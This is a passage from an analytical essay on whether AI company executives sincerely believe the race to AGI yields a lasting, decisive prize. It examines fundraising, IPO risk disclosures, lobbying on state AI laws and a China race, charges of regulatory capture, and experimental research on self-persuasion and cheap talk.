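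Money is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI's first recruits joined, because it was a non-profit and had no shares that could rise in value. The mission mattered more to them, and a mission is more persuasive if only the winner of the race to AGI will shape what follows.

Sutskever's later career shows how valuable a reputation for building AGI became. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. According to Dyos, the company raised $1 billion three months after it was set up. Investors were paying for its founders and their goal, since a company that young could have had little else to offer.

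Hiring people who believe in a mission also creates a risk for executives who do not. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, filed before it sold shares to the public, that employees who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in management if they thought the company was falling short. A cynical chief executive would have to keep up the pretence every day in front of experts who could see the company's research and find work elsewhere. That makes a belief that AI is advancing quickly harder to fake. A belief in a lasting lead is easier to fake, because employees know much less about competitors' work and cannot observe a lead that does not yet exist.

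### Investors and warnings of catastrophe

In September 2026, after people at Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) found that many investors saw no reason to worry and that some saw an advantage: if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said of the attention the warnings attracted, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." A roadshow is the series of meetings at which a company presents itself to investors before its initial public offering (IPO).

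Other people told Peck different things. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, said that the end of civilisation did not necessarily come up in his meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the warnings would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was more concerned about an ordinary failure, such as the one at CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty update.

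Anthropic's share sale two months later showed that the warnings did not put buyers off. The risk section of its prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By the fourth day of the roadshow, NDTV Profit reports, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) records that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

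Anthropic's revenue had grown several times over within a year, which is enough to interest most investors, so we can't conclude that the warnings caused the demand. Companies also have a legal duty to disclose risks, and in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, says that long lists of them are common. Buyers may have treated even the strangest warnings as a formality.

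The argument that danger helps to sell AI does not depend on a decisive prize, because several suppliers could profit if every government and large company had to buy AI for its own defence.

### A motive is not evidence of disbelief

Defenders of the executives reply that people often profit from saying what they believe. A company will advertise an effective drug as eagerly as an ineffective one. Merchant himself supplies an example from the history of AI. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he and his colleagues were "trying to get money for a summer study" in 1956, but he then spent his career working on the subject.

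This reply shows that we cannot conclude that executives disbelieve the claim just because they benefit from it, but it does not show that they are sincere. If an executive would make the same pitch whether or not he believed it, listeners can learn almost nothing about his beliefs from it. Merchant accepts that many people involved clearly do believe in the risks of AI, but he calls the question immaterial because the risks help to sell the product regardless. He may be right for someone who wants to know how the industry raises money. The question matters more to an investor or legislator who has to decide how far to rely on an executive's word.

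A second reply is that professional investors discount sales talk, so executives would gain little by inventing a decisive prize. Singh told Peck that investors were focused on the revenue these companies could earn. That makes sense in 2026, when investors can examine large sales figures. OpenAI's investors in 2019 had no such figures and had to rely much more on what Altman told them.

Discounting the claim also has a limited effect when the prize is so large. An investor who dismisses nine-tenths of the extra $800 billion in the earlier example is still left with $80 billion. She may buy shares in a company whose story she doubts if she expects to sell them later to someone who believes it.

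If investors expect every founder to exaggerate, they may discount even a truthful claim. When a founder honestly says that his company has a 10% chance of a decisive prize, they may hear 1%, so he has to exaggerate too if he wants to leave them with the right impression. Executives could then go on making inflated claims even if investors were hardly deceived. The public would be misled most, because they hear the same claims without knowing how much to discount them.

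## The view that the claim is made to influence regulation

Lobbyists for AI companies usually describe a race between countries. They argue that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, and that China could be that country. Because regulation slows American companies down, they say, the United States should regulate them as little as possible. Some critics think executives promote this story because they want lighter rules. Anthropic's executives face the opposite accusation, that they frighten the public to get rules that would burden their competitors.

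### What the race argument depends on

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions that someone must make to think the United States should race. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it while competitors do not would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The third is that American security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other country is already racing or is likely to start.

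These assumptions are reasons to hurry, but they do not show that any particular law is harmful. A lobbyist who opposes a law also has to assume that it would delay American companies enough to change who wins, and that avoiding this delay matters more than preventing whatever harm the law would prevent. If the United States were twelve months ahead of China and a safety-testing law delayed American companies by one month, they would still be eleven months ahead. The law could make them lose the race only if their lead were very small or if the delays added up over many generations of models.

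If the lead is that small, however, countries that are behind can evidently catch up, which makes it harder to believe that the winner would stay ahead for good. Believers reply that leads will last once AI does most of the research, which it does not yet do.

The lobbyists' version also gives no reason to expect a single winning company. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all built AGI within a few months of one another, the United States would have beaten China, but none of the three would have a decisive lead. An executive could sincerely believe what he tells legislators about China while doubting what he tells investors about his own company.

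### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a submission from Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. He wrote that American AI was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

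OpenAI proposed that the federal government relieve AI companies of state AI rules if they joined a voluntary partnership. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reports that the companies would voluntarily give access to their models in return. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. As an example of what it wanted federal law to override, it named SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, but which the governor had already vetoed in 2024. OpenAI argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

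OpenAI made its most dramatic claim about copyright. It trains its models on protected works and relies on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. Newspapers and authors were suing the company over this. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not rely on fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American companies could still have paid for licences. The race would be over only if licences cost too much or too many owners refused to grant them, and OpenAI did not estimate how much worse its models would be without the disputed material.

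The company also cited competition with China when it asked for tax credits and loans for data centres, exemptions from environmental review and quicker security clearances. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, including at least one in every policy proposal. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

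Technology companies used this argument before AGI entered the debate. Transformer reports that in 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Donald Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet the administration described itself as in a race for global dominance. People can therefore cite the race to oppose regulation without believing in a decisive prize, or even in AGI.

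### The ten-year ban and the election money

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which never became law.

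The race argument does not explain why the ban had to be so long or so broad. If AGI settles the race by about 2030, a ban lasting until 2035 would protect companies for years afterward. The House text also covered automated decision systems in general, such as software that screens job applicants, which has little to do with who builds AGI first. Still, members of Congress wrote the ban, so its scope is better evidence of what they and the lobbyists wanted than of what any AI executive believed.

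In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). Transformer reports that the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It wants one light national framework in place of differing state laws. According to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, critics of tighter rules argue that such rules could "cede growth to China", a much milder warning than permanent defeat.

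Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) gives the same total, but *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million. The network has other branches, including a non-profit that can run advertisements without naming its donors, so outsiders cannot easily check the larger figure. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $50 million from the Brockmans and $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz for the whole election cycle, totals that presumably include gifts to other political groups.

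The network's best-known success came in June 2026, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his congressional primary. The network had spent $8 million against him, while a rival group, Public First, had spent $15 million to help him. Public First supports stricter regulation, and Scripps News found that half of the $80 million raised by its political arm came from Anthropic.

After the November elections, both sides claimed victory. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided. Public First had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won. Leading the Future's success rate was inflated by the many candidates it backed in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to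 Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One of them was Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024.

Before the vote, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. The new House will have a Democratic majority and include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, has called protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. But opponents of regulation need much less support than its advocates. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the group plans to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

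Brockman's $25 million is good evidence that he wanted lighter rules, but it doesn't help much in judging whether he expects a decisive prize. As a co-founder of OpenAI, he has financial reasons to want lighter rules whatever he believes about China.

### Whether China is racing

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the assumption that another country is racing. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues (2025) quote his reasons in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He argues that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West, that it does not match how China describes or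 develops AI, and that many of its promoters gain investment, looser rules or influence from it. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

Transformer's article, which draws on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the article's author and others, gives much of the evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

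Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly but more cautiously conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The caution seems right. A government that was racing might not announce it, and Chinese companies may spend less because American export controls deny them the best chips. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also spoken of pursuing AGI. In 2017 China did set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which is probably where OpenAI got its date, but that goal concerned AI in general.

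Transformer discloses a connection to the dispute through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which has close links with Anthropic. Yet the article also criticises Anthropic's side, naming Dario Amodei as a key promoter of the idea that democracies must reach powerful AI first.

Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race story are no doubt "true believers with legitimate concerns", but one episode in its article is more direct evidence of strategy. The article cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That was the official's judgement, and Altman may have been repeating a rumour he believed. But he was making a factual claim about the present,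 not a forecast, so he should have had a source.

### Whether deregulation would win the race

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether abandoning safety rules would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it makes: that a technological lead would last, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that abandoning them would bring a net gain in national security.

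On the lead, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that such a temporary advantage would not justify permanently giving up safety rules. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he compares them to environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. On security, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually encourages countries to deploy AGI they cannot control.

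His evidence on the lead is the most damaging to the decisive-prize claim, though a gap in test scores does not measure how many months one country is behind another. The comparison with environmental rules is weaker. A review he cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But a car maker can sell a cleaner car for decades, while an AI company may have only a few months before its model is out of date, so a rule that delays the model by two months could matter more.

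Abiri thinks the policy survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. As with fundraising, though, a motive for making the argument does not show that executives disbelieve it.

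### The opposite accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude. He wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence".

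Regulation can favour large companies. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year. That would be half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million, but 0.1% or less of Anthropic's, which is in the tens of billions. Regulation can also hurt open models in particular. Developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model once they have let anyone download it, so a law that made them liable for later misuse might end open releases.

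The charge fits some of Anthropic's positions better than others. The company endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, whose main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei cited this exemption for smaller companies when he answered Sacks. The exemption means the law does little to hold back start-ups, though it may still have given Anthropic an advantage over its large competitors, because Anthropic already published much of the safety information that the law requires. Anthropic's support for export controls on chips fits the charge better, since the controls hold back its Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm.

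The accusers, Sacks and LeCun, had financial interests too. LeCun worked at Meta, which had built its AI strategy on open models, and Transformer lists Meta and Elon Musk's xAI among Sacks's investments. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit Sacks and LeCun as well.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how believers and profiteers can support the same law. His example was American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to reward those who did. The two groups did not have to meet or agree on anything else.

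Andreessen applied this account to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said the Baptists are people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open models. The account fits his own side equally well, because some opponents of regulation sincerely fear a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, and investors in AI companies profit when legislators share that fear.

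Yandle's theory explains why certain laws pass, but it doesn't show how to tell a believer from a profiteer. In his example, the believers (Baptists) and the profiteers (bootleggers) are different people, but an AI executive can be both. Amodei may fear what AI could do and also expect Anthropic to do well under the rules he recommends. The presence of bootleggers also doesn't make the Baptists dishonest, and the Baptists are useful to the bootleggers because they are sincere.

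### A charge that no position could disprove

Some critics say that executives who oppose regulation are protecting their profits, while others say that executives who support it are trying to keep competitors out. If either position counts as proof of self-interest, executives could not show that they were sincere.

Treating both support for a safety law and opposition to it as proof of insincerity is also an arithmetical mistake. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive is insincere, and is about to learn whether he supports the law. If learning that he opposes it would raise her estimate to 60%, learning that he supports it must lower her estimate below 50%, because her possible estimates, weighted by their probability, must average 50%. If she knows that she will be more suspicious whatever she hears, she should be more suspicious already, and his position on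 the law is not evidence about his sincerity.

The accusation that a company makes this claim to influence regulation is untestable if the critic would make it whether the company resisted regulation or asked for it. This mistake is less common than it looks, because the two accusations usually come from different people and concern different companies. Abiri criticises companies that resist regulation, and Sacks criticises one that asks for it. Both could be right if OpenAI gains from weak rules and Anthropic from strict ones.

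To repair this view, the critic should say in advance which rule would hurt the company, and what the company would do about that rule if its leaders meant what they said. The rule has to leave the company worse off compared with its competitors, because a company that would lose $50 million under a rule might still welcome it if a competitor would lose $200 million.

Whether the 2026 calls to slow AI development would benefit the leading company depends on the kind of slowdown. A pause that stops every company at its current level would preserve the leader's advantage, whereas a limit on how capable any model may be would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. If Anthropic's executives campaigned for such a limit while their models were the best, regulatory capture would be a poor explanation for their campaign.

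A national project could test whether executives who invoke China are sincere. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. An executive who thinks an American victory matters most should be willing to hand his researchers and chips to such a programme, even if a competitor ran it. If he supports the programme only when his own company is in charge, he probably cares more about which company wins than which country does.

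OpenAI's 2025 submission contains almost nothing that would pass such a test. OpenAI came closest to accepting a burden when it suggested security requirements for data centres abroad, including protection against model theft. It added "if any" when it mentioned controls on the models themselves, and asked that they be balanced against promoting American products. A company that expected the winner to dominate the world would have strong reasons to propose strict controls against theft, even if they reduced its sales. The absence of such a proposal is modest evidence against the sincerity of OpenAI's race argument, although companies seldom volunteer for burdens when they are asking for favours.

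## The view that interest shapes what executives believe

People who hold this view think an executive's belief in a decisive AGI prize can be both sincere and shaped by her interests. If her company profits from the claim, she may believe it because of that profit, and she would then pass any test of honesty. This could happen in several ways. She may have talked herself into the claim while persuading others. Investors may have backed her because she already believed it. Or her colleagues may sustain a belief that she would have lost elsewhere.

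### Persuading oneself in order to persuade others

People may have evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others, as von Hippel and Trivers argued in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). A liar can give herself away, has to work harder to keep her story straight, and can expect retribution if caught. A person who believes what she says has fewer of these problems. Protection from retribution matters especially to a chief executive who has lost her investors' money, because people usually forgive an honest mistake more readily than a fraud.

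In *Deception and Self-Deception*, the economists Schwardmann and van der Weele (2016) tested this idea with an experiment that they later enlarged to 288 people. Everyone took an intelligence test and competed with three strangers. Half of the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, each participant privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two of their group. The researchers paid for accuracy so that an honest estimate was the most profitable answer.

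Half of the participants must finish in the top two, so the average estimate should have been 50%. Those who expected to persuade someone estimated 62.0% on average, and the others 57.8%. This gap of about four points was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually modest participant. But when the researchers repeated this part of the experiment with 400 more people, they found a gap of about six points, so the effect is probably real.

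They also tested whether confidence helps people persuade. Each persuader saw a coloured ball that indicated the right result three times in four, so some people received misleadingly good or bad news by chance. The persuaders could then say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. For every percentage point that this luck added to a persuader's private confidence, listeners raised their estimate of that person's chances by about a third of a point. About half of the effect seemed to come from what the persuaders said and the rest from how they came across. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found, in a separate experiment, that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance. When these people could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news.

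In both experiments people judged their own abilities, whereas an AI executive makes a claim about the world. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied a situation closer to the executive's. They surveyed 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments, which randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare.

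Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about seven percentage points on how likely it was that a claim helpful to one side was true, such as a poll result about British attitudes to open borders. They also differed by about six points on how likely teams arguing for the motion in other rooms were to win. But they showed little sign of wanting to give more money to charities that supported their side.

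After debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, the gap in factual beliefs was still about five points and the gap in confidence about eight, although debaters could now think of more arguments against their own position. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50, which made no clear difference. The next day, about four-fifths of the effect on factual beliefs remained.

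Differences between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank during the same debates, in which many debaters argued against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when people have to keep arguing for their side. An executive who makes the same pitch to investors, recruits and legislators for years is like a debater who never changes sides.

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) admires the theory but thinks that psychologists apply it too freely. He argues that deceiving oneself is useful only when there is somebody else to deceive. A greater willingness to take risks could lead people to attempt something risky without the inflated confidence they are often said to need. If a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting at those odds, a person can attempt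 it knowing that the chance is 35%, without believing that it is 70%. By the same reasoning, a founder could start an AGI company while giving a decisive prize a 10% chance. Her need to convince investors gives her a reason to inflate that figure, which her ambition alone does not.

Pinker also distinguishes self-deception from ordinary bias. A self-deceived person displays a false belief but still holds the accurate one. The debaters may only have been biased, since thinking of more arguments for their own side was part of what shifted their beliefs. If executives come to believe the claim in this way, they have no hidden doubts that a leaked email could reveal.

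### Investors who choose believers

Interest can also determine who becomes an executive, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 honest people want to found AI companies, and only 20 of them put the chance of a decisive prize above 50%. Investors who reward confidence fund ten of those 20 and nobody else. A journalist who interviews the ten funded founders will find that they all sincerely expect a decisive prize.

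Their agreement isn't evidence for or against the claim. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 would have believed the claim if it were true, and only 20 if it were false. Investors would have funded ten believers in either case, and the journalist would have heard the same ten interviews. If she asked all 1,000, finding 40 believers rather than 20 would be evidence for the claim. But she is unlikely to meet the other 990, because they don't run AI companies.

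Some evidence suggests that investors reward a confident manner. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, used software to analyse the faces, voices and words in more than 1,000 video pitches to five start-up accelerators, which give young companies a small investment and help them grow. One was Y Combinator, which Sam Altman ran before he led OpenAI full-time. Founders who were one standard deviation more positive and passionate were about three percentage points more likely to get funding, an increase of roughly a third over the usual rate. Yet among the funded companies, those with more positive pitches did somewhat worse.

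Hu and Ma then asked business students to invest based on ten such videos. The students wrongly expected the companies with more positive pitches to succeed more often, and this mistake accounted for most of the effect of positivity on their choices. However, the study measured how positive founders seemed, not what they believed. The accelerators also invested at most $150,000 in each company after a short application video, while investors in a large AI company can spend months examining it.

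Some investors are believers themselves. SoftBank, the Japanese company led by Masayoshi Son, and its co-investors put $40 billion into OpenAI. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, a hostile opinion blog, quotes former SoftBank executive Alok Sama as saying that Son talked to him "obsessively" about AI ten years before ChatGPT. Sama also called Son's "unique brand of crazy" a "canny competitive strategy", because competitors often give up when Son backs their rival. If Sama is right, Son's belief is both sincere and profitable. A founder who shares it has an advantage when asking him for money.

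Boards may select for confidence too. In Goel and Thakor's mathematical model (*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, 2008), an overconfident manager is more likely than a rational one to become chief executive, although the board later fires those who are far too confident. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that companies hiring from within tend to choose the more confident candidate. The study covered 10,595 top executives of American companies, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Succession planning checklist*. The study measured overconfidence indirectly, using executives' share options. Promotion is less relevant here than funding, because Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all helped found the companies they lead.

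### Colleagues who agree

When a believer runs a company, the people around her may come to agree with her. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2005) shows in a theoretical model that a manager with strong beliefs attracts employees who share them. People prefer colleagues who share their assumptions, because they expect such colleagues to make the right decisions. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) adds, in a later model, that employees' beliefs also converge because they learn together under the manager's direction. The model predicts that agreement will be strongest among the most important employees and will survive staff turnover.

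Agreement of this kind can make an honest person too confident. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that a decisive prize exists, or odds of 1 to 9. Three colleagues each tell her they have seen a sign that the company's lead will last. If each has seen a different sign, and each sign is twice as likely if the prize exists as if it doesn't, her odds should rise eightfold, to 8 to 9, or about 47%. If all three have seen the same experiment, her odds should only double, to 2 to 9, or about 18%. An executive whose colleagues all read the same internal reports can easily mistake one shared sign for several separate ones.

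Pay and status add to the pressure. An employee who decides that four similar companies will share the market has to accept that her shares are worth less than she hoped. If her colleagues talk of "endgame", as Jacob Coxon says many in the industry do, she may also seem to them to have missed the point of the work. Employees who stop believing in a decisive prize have less reason to stay, and when they leave, those who remain agree more closely.

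This is a plausible account of an AI company, but Van den Steen's models are about companies in general. To test it, a researcher would have to ask employees what they expect when they join and again over several years. AI companies also employ people who openly disagree with their leaders. OpenAI staff, for example, objected to the campaign against Alex Bores that Greg Brockman's political group funded.

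### What the view predicts

The idea that interest shapes belief can explain almost anything an executive says. If she predicts a decisive prize, a critic can reply that her shares made her believe in it. Amodei expects three or four companies to survive, but a critic can say that this belief suits him too, since Anthropic would presumably be one of them and governments would have less reason to fear a monopoly. The same argument can be made about academics who dismiss AGI, since their careers may depend on other methods. As with the accusation about regulation, an explanation that fits every position gives no reason to think any one belief is distorted.

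This view is more useful if each mechanism yields a prediction about timing. If executives talk themselves into the claim, their confidence should rise after they start making the pitch, as the debaters' confidence rose once they knew their side. If investors choose believers, executives should hold the belief before they get funding. If colleagues sustain the belief, it should fade after an executive leaves.

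Shane Legg's record counts against self-persuasion, at least about when AGI will arrive, because he made his forecast before he had a company and has barely changed it since. His record fits selection and simple sincerity equally well. Coxon was still protesting against self-improving AI two months after he left Anthropic, which is some evidence that his colleagues were not sustaining his belief, though two months is a short time. Both cases concern AGI's timing and danger, and neither man was defending the idea of a lasting lead.

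This view's predictions should differ most clearly from those of simple sincerity when executives receive unwelcome evidence. Suppose an executive gives the claim an 80% chance, and a competitor then matches her company's best model within weeks. If such a match is four times as likely when leads do not last as when they do, her estimate should fall to 50%. If she explains part of the evidence away and treats the match as twice as likely, it will fall only to 67%.

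Slow updating alone does not show that her belief is motivated, because a sincere person may have good reasons to distrust one result. If her belief is motivated, she would update slowly only when the news is bad. Given equally strong evidence for the claim, she would accept it in full and raise her estimate to 94%. An observer therefore has to compare her reactions to good and bad news of similar strength.

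The experimental evidence for this prediction is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence itself. In their 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that people who expected to persuade others responded less to objective feedback, but they left this finding out of the abstract when they published the enlarged study. The one-sided searches that Soldà and colleagues observed are also consistent with the prediction. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study which found that managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives also spend too little on information. An outsider could check for this at an AI company by asking whether its leaders have ever commissioned a serious study of how quickly competitors catch up.

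This test is hard to apply to executives who say that no lead matters until AI does most of the research, because on that view a competitor's success today is hardly unwelcome evidence.

### From the laboratory to the chief executive

The experiments are better evidence that interest can shift belief than of how much it does. Participants in the intelligence-test study were about 23 years old on average, competed for €15, and gave their estimates soon after hearing about the money. Their beliefs moved by four to six points. No experiment here produced a shift close to the 80 points needed to move an executive from 10% to 90% confidence in a decisive prize.

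Effects may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues measured three outcomes among debaters, and the average effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Executives also have better information than students and may lose a great deal by being wrong. Experience still offers only partial protection, since the more experienced debaters shifted about half as much as the others in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence that their side had the better case. The claim that a lead will last is closer to that kind of judgment than to a fact someone can look up.

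Other differences suggest larger effects among executives. They have billions of dollars at stake, they repeat the claim for years, and they may wait a decade to find out whether they were right. Selection and agreement among colleagues could add to the effect of self-persuasion. It is reasonable to expect some distortion toward an executive's interests, but these studies can't show how much, or whether a particular executive's belief is distorted.

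### Sincere speakers and reliable sources

A speaker is a reliable source if she is much less likely to make a claim when it is false. Someone can easily be sincere without being reliable, so outsiders who ask only whether an executive is lying may trust her too much once they decide she is not.

Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of sincerely endorsing the decisive-prize claim if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false, because her interests and her colleagues push her towards it either way. Her endorsement is only one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so an investor who began with an estimate of 10% should raise it to about 14%. If the chance were 90% in both cases, the investor should not change his estimate at all, even if she is obviously sincere.

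He can still learn from her reasons. If she gives him figures showing that her company's models are improving faster each month because they do more of the research, he can check the figures and ask a competitor about them. Her interest in the answer doesn't make the figures wrong, though it gives him reason to ask which figures she left out.

An executive's sincerity helps people predict what she will do. If she truly expects the winner of the AGI race to take everything, she may accept risks that a cynical executive would avoid, because she thinks coming second would be ruinous. A regulator might therefore have more to fear from her than from an executive who promotes the idea of a decisive prize but privately expects several companies to share the market.

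## What kind of evidence can separate belief from strategy

When an executive tells investors that nobody will catch the first company to build AGI, the statement alone fits all four explanations of why he might say it. To choose between them, an outsider needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Economists have studied this kind of evidence because employers and investors often have to learn from people who know more than they do and want to influence them.

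### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that has the same consequences for the speaker whether it is true or false. An executive's forecast in an interview is usually cheap talk, since nobody can check it yet and it doesn't commit the executive to anything. Cheap talk can be honest, but a listener who knows the speaker's interests can't take it at face value.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows a figure that the listener doesn't. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. The listener knows what the speaker wants and allows for it. The paper shows that the speaker will report, at best, a rough category such as "low" or "high" rather than the exact figure.

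Suppose an executive knows how likely a decisive prize is, and an investor wants to invest an amount that suits the true probability. The executive wants her to act as if the probability were ten points higher than it is. If she believed his figures, he would say 50% when the probability was 40%. She would learn to subtract ten points, he would add another ten to compensate, and his exact figures would soon mean nothing.

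Even so, the executive can credibly report rough categories. If the investor starts out thinking that every probability is equally likely, he can tell her whether the figure is above or below 30%, but nothing more precise. Her average estimate is then 15% if he says "low" and 65% if he says "high". An executive who privately thinks 25% wants her to act on 35%. Saying "low" leaves her 20 points short of that, while saying "high" takes her 30 points past it, so he honestly says "low".

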